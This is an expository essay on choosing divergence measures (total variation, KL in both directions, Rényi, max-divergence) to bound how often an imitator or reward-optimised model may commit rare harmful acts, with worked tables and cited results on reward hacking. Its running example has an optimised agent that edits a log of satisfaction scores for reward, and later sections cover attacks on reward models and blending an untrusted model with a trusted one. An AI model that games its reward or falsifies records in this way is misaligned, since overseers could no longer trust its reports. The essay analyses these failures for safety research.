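# Choosing a divergence to bound an imitator: KL, reverse KL, total variation, Rényi or max-divergence

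## What is being bounded, and what are the candidate measures?

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying records of someone else's actions, such as e-mails, lines of code or turns of a steering wheel. From these records it learns a probability for each action it could take next, given everything that has happened so far. Researchers call the person or pool of people behind the records the demonstrator, and the trained system the imitator. Both turn a history into a distribution over next actions, so we can compare them like any two probability distributions. Here h is the demonstrator's distribution and π is the imitator's. An outcome x is either one action or a whole run of them. An event E is any set of outcomes, such as every run in which the system deletes a customer's backups.

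Imitation is attractive for safety because if people almost never do some terrible thing, a good enough copy of people should almost never do it either. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this idea against six arguments that an advanced imitator would drive humanity extinct. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell from a person.

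Nobody seems to have data on what a person would do with sudden power over everyone else. This limits what closeness to h can guarantee, because π inherits only as much safety as h has in the situation at hand. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) address this by trusting the demonstrator only to avoid the particular bad outcomes in question.

A faithful copy also cannot do much better than the original, so developers often train the imitator further to earn reward and penalise it for straying from its starting point. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the standard recipe for language models. The penalty limits how far the model can move from the imitator, while optimisation pushes it towards that limit. How much harm the model can do within the limit depends on the measure that defines it.

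### Differences and ratios

Suppose the chance of one bad event rises from 1% to 2%, and the chance of another rises from one in a billion to 1%. The differences are almost equal, at 0.01 and 0.009999999, but the ratios are 2 and ten million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that the first increase should worry us much less. People tolerate one-in-ten mishaps, and they keep most truly devastating events below even a 1% chance. There is no similar limit on how bad a one-in-a-billion event can be.

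A little algebra shows why this makes the ratio the natural quantity. Let L be the damage that E does, and suppose that people keep each kind of harmful act rare enough for h(E)·L to stay under some ceiling B. The imitator's expected damage from E is then

π(E)·L = [π(E)/h(E)] · h(E)·L ≤ [π(E)/h(E)] · B.

A bound on the ratio tells us how far the imitator can exceed the level of harm that people already accept, even if nobody knows L. With a bound on the difference π(E) − h(E), we would also need L, which is hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened.

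This supposition about people can fail. People are careless about harms they cannot see. Many acts are also rare because they are pointless, like answering a billing question in rhyme, and a measure built on ratios penalizes those just as strongly. Still, "people keep this very rare, for good reason" seems a fair description of the acts that matter in a safety case.

Michael Cohen said as much in an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of agents that can defer to a human advisor. Kosoy had explained that her result extends to an advisor who sometimes takes unsafe actions, as long as the probability of those actions is far below a known lower bound on the probability of an optimal action. Cohen replied that he cared most about the ratio between the advisor's probability of the unsafe action and the agent's, in a setting where the programmers know no bounds on the advisor's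 probabilities in advance. Kosoy answered that her bounds did not form a ratio, though there was some relationship between the two probabilities. She attributed the difference to their aims. Cohen wanted a good imitation of the advisor, while she wanted near-optimal performance, which the advisor does not achieve and which requires stronger assumptions.

In the discussion under the 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter asked whether Cohen's imitator could keep the probability of catastrophe to at most (1+ε) times the demonstrator's. Cohen thought so but had not proved it. His closest bound had a constant of around 40 and also depended on the imitator's prior probability for the true model of the demonstrator. He put 75% probability on the problem being the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

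This gives two kinds of guarantee, an additive one of the form π(E) ≤ h(E) + ε and a multiplicative one of the form π(E) ≤ c·h(E). With ε = 0.001 and c = 10, if the human commits an act with probability 10^-6, the additive guarantee limits the imitator's probability to just over one in a thousand, while the multiplicative guarantee limits it to one in a hundred thousand. If the human commits the act 30% of the time, the additive limit is 30.1% and the multiplicative limit is 300%, which is no restriction.

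### The measures

The measures below are different ways of summarizing the likelihood ratio r(x) = π(x)/h(x), which is how many times likelier the imitator is than the human to produce x.

**Total variation** is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any one event:

TV(π, h) = max over E of |π(E) − h(E)| = ½ Σ |π(x) − h(x)|.

The two expressions agree because the event with the largest probability gap consists of every outcome that is more likely under π than under h. Both distributions sum to 1, so π's surplus on that event equals its deficit everywhere else, and each is half of the total absolute difference. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and is symmetric in π and h.

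**KL divergence** (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of a ratio, and here the order matters:

forward KL: KL(h‖π) = Σ h(x) log [h(x)/π(x)]

reverse KL: KL(π‖h) = Σ π(x) log [π(x)/h(x)].

KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Forward KL therefore averages over what the human does, and reverse KL over what the imitator does. Cohen and colleagues interpret reverse KL in terms of an observer who is unsure whether the human or the imitator is acting. It is the amount of evidence for the imitator that the observer can expect to gather when the imitator is in fact acting. Forward KL is the expected evidence for the human when the human is acting.

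Ordinary imitation training reduces forward KL. It scores the imitator by the average of −log π(x) over actions that people took. That average equals KL(h‖π) plus a term that depends only on h, so lowering the score lowers the forward KL. The reward-training recipe penalises a reverse KL, averaged over the optimised system's actions. A single pipeline can therefore contain both directions, each comparing a different pair of distributions.

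**Rényi divergence** of order a, for a above 1, is

D_a(π‖h) = [1/(a − 1)] · log Σ π(x)^a h(x)^(1−a).

The sum equals the average of r(x)^(a−1) over the imitator's behaviour. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio. At order 11, the average is of the ratio's tenth power, so a single act with a very large ratio can outweigh everything else the imitator does. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. As the order falls towards 1, the divergence tends to reverse KL, provided that the divergence is finite at some order above 1 or reverse KL is infinite.

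**Max-divergence** is the limit at the other end, as a grows without bound:

D_∞(π‖h) = log max over x of π(x)/h(x).

Max-divergence depends only on the largest ratio π(x)/h(x), with no averaging over outcomes. Bounding it by log c is the same as imposing a likelihood-ratio cap, π(x) ≤ c·h(x) for every outcome x. Summing over the outcomes in an event E gives π(E) ≤ c·h(E), which is the multiplicative guarantee. van Erven and Harremoës show that the largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over outcomes, so capping every outcome is equivalent to capping every event. Approximate max-divergence is a softer version that requires π(E) ≤ c·h(E) + δ for every E, where δ is a small additive allowance.

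How much the orders disagree depends on how uneven the ratio is. If an imitator behaves exactly like the human except that it stays inside a set A containing half of the human's behaviour, its ratio is 2 wherever it acts, and every order from reverse KL to max-divergence gives log 2. Van Erven and Harremoës state the general rule that, for any such set A, the divergence is −log h(A) at all orders. The choice of order matters a great deal when an imitator multiplies the probability of one rare act by a thousand and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

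### Names that do not match

Papers define total variation differently, so their values can be compared only after checking the formula. Van Erven and Harremoës omit the factor ½, which gives a maximum of 2, and note in a footnote that the halved version is also common. Cryptographers use the halved version and call it statistical distance, as in Prest's *f-Divergences in Statistical Security Proofs* (2021).

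KL divergence is also called relative entropy or informational divergence (*Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem*, 2016). The meanings of "forward" and "reverse" depend on which distribution an author treats as the reference. Phrases such as "from imitator to demonstrator", which Cohen and colleagues use in their imitation-learning paper for the divergence with π as its first argument, are also ambiguous without the formula.

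Some definitions of Rényi divergence include a logarithm and others don't. Prest defines it without one, so his value is the exponential of the value here. For example, 0.69 becomes 2, and his version at infinite order is the cap c itself. The χ²-divergence equals Prest's value at order 2 minus one. Max-divergence appears in the literature on data compression as "worst-case regret". All values below use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

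### From whole distributions to a single event

A divergence compares two distributions over everything an agent might do, while a safety case usually concerns only whether some event E happens. The data-processing inequality connects the two. It states that applying the same operation to both distributions, such as recording only whether E happened, cannot increase the divergence between them. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) gives the intuition that a common mapping can only make two distributions more similar.

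van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for Rényi divergence at every order, which covers KL in both directions and max-divergence. Prest states it for f-divergences, a class that includes total variation. The reason is short. Each of these measures, max-divergence aside, comes from an average under h of some convex function of the ratio r. For total variation the function is ½|r − 1|, for forward KL it is −log r, for reverse KL it is r·log r, and for Rényi divergence it is r^a, with a logarithm taken afterwards. Merging several outcomes into one event replaces their separate ratios by the average ratio. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality), so merging cannot raise the total. Max-divergence obeys the same rule for a simpler reason, since an average ratio cannot exceed the largest one.

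The crudest possible operation reports 1 if E happened and 0 if it did not. This reduces the human's behaviour to one number, p = h(E), and the imitator's to another, q = π(E). The divergence between these two coin-flips is no larger than the divergence between π and h, so a budget that limits the divergence between π and h also limits the one between the coin-flips, and one can solve for the largest q that the budget permits. Prest uses this step in security proofs, where the 0 or 1 records whether an attacker won a game.

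The resulting bound is also the best available without further information. Given p and any target q, one can build an imitator by multiplying the human's probabilities by q/p inside E and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) outside it. The ratio of the imitator's probabilities to the human's is then constant inside E and constant outside it, so merging loses nothing and the full divergence equals the two-outcome one. When a measure gives a weak bound on a rare event, a better derivation therefore can't tighten it, because some imitator within the budget does behave that badly.

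### One pair of distributions, worked through

Suppose the human commits a harmful act with probability p = 10^-6 and the imitator does so with probability q = 10^-3. The imitator's probabilities for all other behaviour are the human's, scaled down slightly by the same factor so that the total is still 1. The table gives each measure for this pair and, for contrast, for a change from 1% to 2%.

| Measure | Two-outcome formula (q above p) | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 1% to 2% |
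|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | q − p | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL | p log(p/q) + (1−p) log[(1−p)/(1−q)] | 0.00099 | 0.0031 |
| Reverse KL | q log(q/p) + (1−q) log[(1−q)/(1−p)] | 0.0059 | 0.0039 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log[q²/p + (1−q)²/(1−p)] | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| Max-divergence | log(q/p) | 6.9 | 0.69 |

Each column describes one imitator. The values within a column are not on a common scale (total variation cannot exceed 1, and the others have no upper limit), so comparing across a row is more informative. Total variation is ten times larger for the doubling from 1% to 2% than for the thousandfold rise, and forward KL is about three times larger. For the thousandfold rise, reverse KL is larger by a factor of about 1.5, Rényi divergence of order 2 by a factor of nearly 70, and max-divergence by a factor of 10.

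The pattern arises because the harmful act has weight 10^-6 in every average under h. It contributes substantially to an average only if the function of r grows fast enough to offset that weight at r = 1000.

The harmful act contributes about 500 × 10^-6, or 0.0005, to total variation, and the imitator's slight shortfall on ordinary behaviour adds the same amount again. For forward KL the function is −log 1000, which is negative, so the harmful act *lowers* the divergence by 0.0000069. All of the 0.00099 comes from the imitator doing a little less of everything else. An imitator that gave the same thousandth of its probability to a harmless act with a human probability of 10^-6 would get an identical score.

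For reverse KL, the harmful act contributes 1000 × 6.9 × 10^-6 = 0.0069, and ordinary behaviour subtracts 0.0010. Lowering p from 10^-6 to 10^-9 would make the ratio 1000 times larger but only double the act's contribution, to 0.0138, because the ratio enters through a logarithm. For Rényi divergence of order 2, the function is r², which is a million here. Multiplied by the weight of 10^-6, it contributes 1, so the sum inside the logarithm rises from 1, its value for identical distributions, to almost 2. Max-divergence applies no weight and equals log 1000.

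Cohen and colleagues recommend reverse KL for regularising an agent because it penalises acts that are improbable under the base policy, even when norms of the difference between the policies are small. The pair here supports their point, since its reverse KL is 0.0059 nats, about six times its total variation. But a budget of 0.01 nats on reverse KL would still admit this imitator, despite the thousandfold rise in probability.

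## What do total variation and forward KL promise about a rare act?

Because total variation is the largest gap in the probability of any event, a limit of ε on it gives the additive guarantee at once:

π(E) ≤ h(E) + ε.

A bound of ε on total variation allows an imitator to make a single catastrophic act more likely by ε, however rarely the human takes it. This happens if the imitator copies the human's distribution but moves a total probability of ε from ordinary acts to the catastrophic one, which makes the total variation exactly ε. With ε = 0.01, an act the human takes once in a million times, or even once in a billion, can become one the imitator takes about once in a hundred.

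An imitator that puts all its error on one disaster seems unlikely if it was trained only to copy. A system that learns from limited data makes many small mistakes, in its choice of words or the order in which it does things, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all led to the same disaster. The bound does not rule this out, however, and we can no longer reasonably expect the mistakes to stay scattered once developers train the imitator further to earn reward.

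### What an optimiser does with the allowance

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this case. Their agent has a utility function over whole histories and a model of how the world responds to its actions. Among all policies within a fixed total variation of a base policy, it follows the one with the highest expected utility. An action counts as optimal if no alternative leads to higher expected utility, assuming that the agent acts optimally from then on. Theorem 2 states that if the constrained agent gives an action more probability than the base policy does, that action is optimal. (Their formula for the distance omits the factor ½, which rescales the limit and leaves the result alone.)

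The proof works by moving probability from one action to another. Suppose an action that is not optimal has gained probability relative to the base policy, and we move a small part of that gain to an optimal action. Lowering the first action's probability brings the policy closer to the base policy by the amount moved, because that action was above its base probability. Raising the optimal action's probability moves the policy away by at most the same amount. The new policy therefore stays within the limit and has higher expected utility, so the old policy was not the best one allowed. Cohen and colleagues apply this argument to complete sequences of actions and observations.

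The proof does not depend on the quality of the base policy, so the theorem holds even if that policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person. Developers impose such limits because they suspect that the utility function is flawed and that its top-ranked acts may be harmful. Under a total variation limit, only those acts can become more likely.

For example, a customer-service worker might answer the customer 90% of the time, pass the case to a colleague just under 10% of the time, and edit the log of satisfaction scores once in a million cases. An agent trained from this worker's records earns a reward of 0.6 for answering, 0.5 for passing the case on and 1 for editing the log. With a total variation limit of 0.01, the best policy edits the log in 1.0001% of cases. It takes all of that extra probability from passing cases on, which earns least, and still answers 90% of the time.

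The theorem describes an exact maximiser. A weaker optimiser would probably use part of its allowance on actions that are good but not optimal, but more training should bring it closer to the exact solution.

### The forward KL bound

For forward KL, the bound comes from the two-outcome calculation, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, also use for a family of related results. With p = h(E) and q = π(E), a forward KL limit of ε requires

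p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ ε.

Now let p fall to zero while q stays fixed. The first term vanishes, because p shrinks faster than log(p/q) grows in size. The second tends to −log(1 − q). What remains is −log(1 − q) ≤ ε, or

π(E) ≤ 1 − exp(−ε),

which is about ε when ε is small. The guarantee is additive again. There is a simple way to read the formula: the imitator must reserve a share exp(−ε) of its probability for things that people do, and forward KL places no restriction on how it uses the rest.

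For p = 10^-6 and ε = 0.01, solving the full forward KL inequality numerically gives q ≤ 0.00996. Total variation with the same limit gives q ≤ 0.010001. Although the two measures average different quantities, both allow a one-in-a-million act to become about ten thousand times more likely.

An optimiser exploits the forward KL limit similarly. Its best policy gives each action a probability proportional to h(x)/(μ − r(x)), where r(x) is the action's reward and μ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. For the top-ranked action the divisor is close to zero, so the action's probability can be far larger than h(x), even when h(x) is tiny. In the customer-service example, a forward KL limit of 0.01 leads to log-editing in 0.79% of cases. Answering also rises, to 91.1%, while passing the case on falls to 8.1%. The optimal action is therefore no longer the only one to gain, but log-editing,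 the harmful act, is still nearly eight thousand times likelier than before.

### Why Pinsker's inequality is too pessimistic here

Many texts convert KL divergence into a statement about events through Pinsker's inequality,

TV(π, h) ≤ √(KL/2),

which holds for KL in either direction. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Pinsker with the first bound of this type, in 1964, and traces a series of later refinements. Combined with the event bound, the inequality gives π(E) ≤ h(E) + √(ε/2). For ε = 0.01 the slack is 0.071, about seven times what forward KL really permits for a rare act.

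Pinsker's inequality must hold for every pair of distributions, and the pairs that come closest to violating it are nearly fair coins. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) proves that it is tight by comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + t. The KL divergence between them is about 2t² for small t, so the inequality gives a bound of about √(2t²/2) = t, which is the true gap. The constant therefore can't be improved, and the bound has to use the square of the gap because the divergence is quadratic for nearly fair coins. For a rare event, the divergence is close to q once q is much larger than p, so a small increase in its probability adds far more divergence than the square would suggest.

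The table gives the largest π(E) that a limit of 0.01 allows.

| h(E) | Total variation | Forward KL, solved exactly | Forward KL, through Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.570 | 0.571 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.081 |
| 10^-6 | 0.0100 | 0.00996 | 0.0707 |
| 10^-9 | 0.0100 | 0.00995 | 0.0707 |

Forward KL lets the imitator's probability exceed the human's by seven percentage points on an act the human takes half the time, but by only one point on a rare act. This improves on Pinsker's inequality, but the last two rows are almost identical, so making the act a thousand times rarer for the human barely changes how likely the imitator may be to do it.

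The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same two-outcome formula to estimate error rates from samples, and notes that it has no closed-form solution for q but is easy to solve numerically. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, q ≤ p + √(2pε) + 2ε, can be worked out by hand and gives 0.020 for the one-in-a-million act. This is twice the exact answer, but it shrinks in proportion to ε.

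Pinsker's inequality is uninformative at large budgets, since at 2 nats it allows a total variation of 1, the maximum. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), stays below 1 for any finite KL, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that it gives the tighter bound above 1.594 nats. At 2 nats, the exact forward KL bound on the imitator's probability of a rare act is 86%. This rules out an imitator that always commits the act, but it is too weak for a safety case.

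### Omissions

Forward KL is much better at controlling the opposite failure, where the imitator leaves out something people do. Each human action x contributes h(x) log[h(x)/π(x)], which grows without limit as π(x) falls to zero. Ordinary imitation training minimises forward KL, so it penalises a model for failing to anticipate what people did.

Some omissions matter for safety. Suppose the customer-service worker stops and calls a manager in 1% of cases. A total variation limit of 0.01 allows the imitator to never call the manager, while a forward KL limit of 0.01 requires it to call in at least 0.16% of cases, roughly a sixth of the human rate.

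The protection is weaker for habits that are rare overall. If people press an emergency stop once in a million shifts, the term for pressing it has a weight of one in a million, so an imitator can stay within 0.01 nats while almost never pressing it. The result is different if the limit applies separately after every history rather than to average behaviour. If people press the stop 99% of the time in an emergency, a limit of 0.01 nats in that situation requires the imitator to press it at least 96.9% of the time.

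### When the harm has a known maximum

The strengths of total variation are clearest where the worst possible loss is modest and known. Let L(x) be the harm from outcome x, somewhere between a minimum and a maximum. Wherever the imitator is likelier than the human to act, its surplus probability adds up to at most ε, and this surplus adds at most ε times the maximum harm. The matching deficit elsewhere removes at least the same amount of probability times the minimum harm. Hence

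expected harm under π ≤ expected harm under h + ε · (maximum − minimum).

Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013), in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, study this problem for engineers who have a nominal model of a system and want to know how bad the average outcome could be if the true distribution lies within some distance of it. The worst distribution, which they derive in closed form, moves probability from the outcomes with the lowest pay-off to those with the highest, as the reward-seeking agent did with its log. They measure total variation distance on a scale from 0 to 2, so their formula uses half of it.

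Suppose the worst thing the customer-service agent can do is issue an undeserved refund of £500. If the total variation between the agent and people is 0.01, the agent's expected loss per conversation is at most £5 more than theirs. We can calculate this limit without listing the ways the agent might go wrong or estimating how often people make each mistake. If people wrongly refund the full amount in 10% of conversations, their expected loss is £50. The total variation limit then allows the agent an expected loss of up to £55, while a likelihood-ratio cap of 2 allows up to £100.

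A forward KL limit gives a similar result. Pinsker's inequality is the right bound to use here because the extra harm may come from common events. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the added loss is at most £35.

Total variation is also symmetric, so one number bounds both what the imitator adds and what it leaves out. It obeys the triangle inequality and is always finite. Charalambous and colleagues stress that it can compare distributions even when one puts probability on outcomes that the other excludes, whereas relative entropy requires the nominal model to allow for them.

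These guarantees are of little use when the maximum harm is very large. If an act costs £1 billion and people commit it with probability 10^-6 per task, their expected harm is £1,000 per task. A total variation of 0.01 lets the imitator add up to £10 million to that.

### How small the limit would have to be

Suppose that we want the imitator to commit an act at most r times as often as the human. The total variation limit must then be (r − 1)·h(E). The forward KL limit must be about (r − 1 − log r)·h(E), provided that the act stays rare for both. For a one-in-a-million act the values are:

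| Largest tolerable increase | Total variation limit | Forward KL limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 3.1 × 10^-7 |
| Tenfold | 9.0 × 10^-6 | 6.7 × 10^-6 |

A designer who used Pinsker's inequality to keep the imitator from more than doubling the act's probability would set ε to 2 × 10^-12 nats, about 150,000 times stricter than necessary. Even the correct limits are proportional to h(E), so the designer has to know how rare the act is before choosing ε, and a rarer act needs a smaller ε.

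Bai, Langlois and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*: the total variation bound helps a security proof only if the distance is smaller than the probability of every attack the proof must handle. Cryptographers can often meet this condition by widening the random noise in a scheme. They customarily bring its distribution within 2^−λ of the ideal one, where λ is the security parameter, commonly 128 or more. An imitator trained on records of people has no comparable parameter to adjust.

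Harmless differences between the imitator and people would also count toward these limits. If people open 60% of their e-mails with "Hi" and the imitator opens 61% that way, the total variation is at least 0.01, which is ten thousand times the limit needed to keep a one-in-a-million act within a factor of two. The forward KL is at least 0.0002 nats, nearly 700 times its limit.

Prest gives an example of such a false alarm. PRIMEINC, a popular method for generating the secret primes used in RSA encryption, picks a random odd number and steps upwards until it reaches a prime. As the numbers get longer, its total variation from a uniform choice of primes approaches 0.86, which seems far too high to be secure. Under suitable conditions, however, no prime is more than a constant factor more likely under PRIMEINC than under a uniform choice. An attack with a negligible chance of success against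 uniformly chosen primes therefore also has a negligible chance against primes from PRIMEINC.

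## How much does reverse KL promise about a rare act?

Reverse KL averages log(π/h) over the imitator's own behaviour, so it counts an act heavily if the imitator does it often and the human almost never does. With p = h(E) and q = π(E), a limit of ε requires

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ ε.

Under forward KL, the limit on q settled near ε as p fell to zero. The first term of reverse KL contains q log(1/p), which would grow indefinitely as p fell if q stayed fixed, so q has to fall too.

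To see how fast, separate the logarithms. The left-hand side equals

q log(1/p) + (1 − q) log[1/(1 − p)] − H(q),

where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, and a coin's entropy is at most log 2. That leaves q log(1/p) ≤ ε + log 2, or

π(E) ≤ (ε + log 2) / log(1/h(E)).

The permitted probability falls as h(E) falls, but only logarithmically. The table gives the largest π(E) that each budget allows, found by solving the original inequality numerically.

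| h(E) | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.0082 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^-6 | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10^-9 | 0.00079 | 0.0068 | 0.059 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 10^-12 | 0.00052 | 0.0047 | 0.043 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

With a limit of 0.01, reverse KL allows the imitator to take an act 0.16% of the time if the human takes it one time in a million, compared with about 1% under total variation or forward KL. But if the act becomes a million times rarer for the human, the maximum under reverse KL falls only threefold.

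The simple formula is accurate for large budgets. With p = 10^-6, it gives 0.77 at 10 nats, where the exact value is 0.76. At 0.01 nats it gives 0.051, which is more than thirty times too high, because log 2 is much larger than ε. For small budgets, a better approximation is q ≈ ε/[log(q/p) − 1], which holds when q is small but much larger than p.

### The price of certainty

If the imitator always commits the act, then q = 1 and the reverse KL is log(1/p). That is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million act and about 28 for a one-in-a-trillion act. Each further thousandfold drop in the human's probability adds only 6.9 nats. If the imitator commits the one-in-a-trillion act 1% of the time, the reverse KL is about 0.22 nats.

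These KL values are small compared with some limits that researchers have tried, such as the 10 and 20 nats in a language-model experiment by Cohen and colleagues. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, attributes the weakness to how the penalty grows. The KL penalty grows linearly with the log-ratio, while the χ² penalty grows exponentially. In tests across five environments, χ² often prevented reward hacking better than KL did.

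### What an optimiser does with the budget

The policy that earns the most reward within a reverse KL limit gives each action a probability proportional to h(x)·exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the action's reward and the limit determines β.

In the customer-service example, where the worker edits the log once in a million cases, the best policy within 0.01 nats of reverse KL edits it about nine times per million. That is about a thousand times less often than under total variation (1% of cases) or forward KL (0.79%). The optimiser uses nearly all of the 0.01 nats to answer more often (94% of cases, up from 90%), because that gains more reward per nat than a rare act does. This is good evidence for Cohen and colleagues' view that other metrics behave much worse.

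How often the best policy edits the log depends on the reward, though. If a flaw in the reward function makes editing the log worth 10 instead of 1, the best policy does it in 0.15% of cases, almost the maximum that any policy could reach within the limit. An optimiser will use some of its allowed divergence on a rare act once the act's extra reward is large enough compared with log(1/p).

A developer might still hope to use a KL limit to gain some ability from a powerful model of unknown safety. The developer blends its next-word probabilities with those of a weaker, trusted model, giving the powerful model as much weight as the limit allows. Here h is the trusted model. If its rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a limit of ε lets the average reward rise by at most s√(2ε).

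Raising the budget from 0.01 nats to 1 nat increases the possible reward gain tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.4 standard deviations. It also raises the ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe sixtyfold, from 0.16% to 9.5%, if the trusted model would attempt it one time in a million. A tight budget therefore reduces the possible risk by a larger factor than the possible reward. But even at 0.01 nats, the blend could attempt the catastrophe about 1,600 times as often as the trusted model would, and security measures that worked against the weaker model may fail at that rate.

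An alternative is truncation, which lets the powerful model choose freely among the trusted model's most likely actions, keeping enough of them to cover 98% of the trusted model's probability. Anything in the discarded 2% becomes impossible, whatever reward it would earn. This can rule out useful actions, such as calling a manager in the 1% of cases that need one. Truncation also doesn't limit how often the powerful model takes the actions that remain. An action that the trusted model takes 3% of the time is always kept, and the powerful model may then take it every time. When the trusted model spreads its probability over many options, such as the many ways to word a letter, even one-in-a-million options can be kept.

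### When harm is heavy-tailed

So far the harm from E has been a fixed amount. Suppose instead that the harm varies, with worse outcomes rarer but never impossible. A quantity is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns are an example.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a small reverse KL does not bound the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. Given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with a mean as large as one likes and a reverse KL from the original as small as one likes. They study reward, but the theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm.

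The construction scales up the probability of outcomes whose harm L exceeds a threshold t until their total probability is c/t, then scales down the rest to compensate. Because each of these outcomes has harm above t, together they contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t)·log(1/h(L > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises, while the contribution to the mean remains at least c.

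For instance, suppose the human causes harm above £t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. The average harm is then £2. An imitator that raises the probability of harm above £1 million from 10^-12 to 10^-4 adds about £200 to the average, and its reverse KL from the human is 0.0017 nats. One that raises the probability of harm above £1 billion from 10^-18 to 10^-6 adds about £2,000, and its reverse KL is only 0.000027 nats. The second imitator adds ten times as much harm, even though it is far closer to the human by reverse KL. Real harms do have some maximum, so the average can climb only until it nears that maximum, but the maximum may be too high for this limit to be reassuring.

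Light tails change the result. For any β > 0,

average harm under π ≤ β·ε + β·log[average of exp(L/β) under h].

The inequality gives a useful bound only if the average on the right is finite for some β, which is true when the tail is light and false when it is heavy. For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that a limited KL keeps the mean bounded, and that the mean returns to its original value as the KL goes to zero.

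In one analysis of training, the reward is true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is not, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than it. If both parts are light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty enough makes the best policy arbitrarily useful.

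These results describe which policies exist or are optimal, and training may find others. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow during training than KL is to shrink to zero. They also note that bounding the reward rules out the problem. But bounding the reward doesn't bound the harm, and a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

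### Evidence from reward models

The theorem's relevance to language models depends partly on the tails of the score distributions of their reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human judgement during training. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed, and so were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

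Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a gradient-based attack. The best string was so improbable under the chat model that using it for 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, but warned that they had not searched every string and that future reward models might differ.

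I would be cautious about taking comfort from that figure, because it applies to one exact string, whose log-probability was about −1,340. An agent can delete a customer's backups through a huge number of command sequences, and their probabilities add up, so the deletion can require far less divergence than any single string.

Later tests suggest that the tail can change once an optimiser targets it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept climbing while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score levelled off instead. All the runs used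 the same penalty coefficient, and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so a stronger penalty may explain part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to attack a reward model directly with sequences of tokens, which can earn very high scores even when they decode to nonsense. They did not add a heavy tail this time, but under KL the upper tail still grew well beyond that of a normal distribution, and the independent score again rose and then fell.

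Light tails alone are not enough either. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They scored 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, and the scores are normally distributed, increasing N helps at first but eventually makes the highest-scoring answer more likely to be wrong. The reassuring theorem of Kwa and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that the error is independent of whether the answer is right.

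The shape of the tail may also vary between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and estimates, for each prompt, how quickly rewards become rarer near the maximum.

### What a small budget secures

Cohen and colleagues value reverse KL for keeping unlikely disasters unlikely, but whether it does so depends on the budget. A budget of 10 nats lets the imitator make a one-in-a-million act likely. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the act stays unlikely, with a probability below one in 600. Reverse KL also forbids any act to which the human gives probability zero, because the divergence would be infinite if the imitator gave it any chance.

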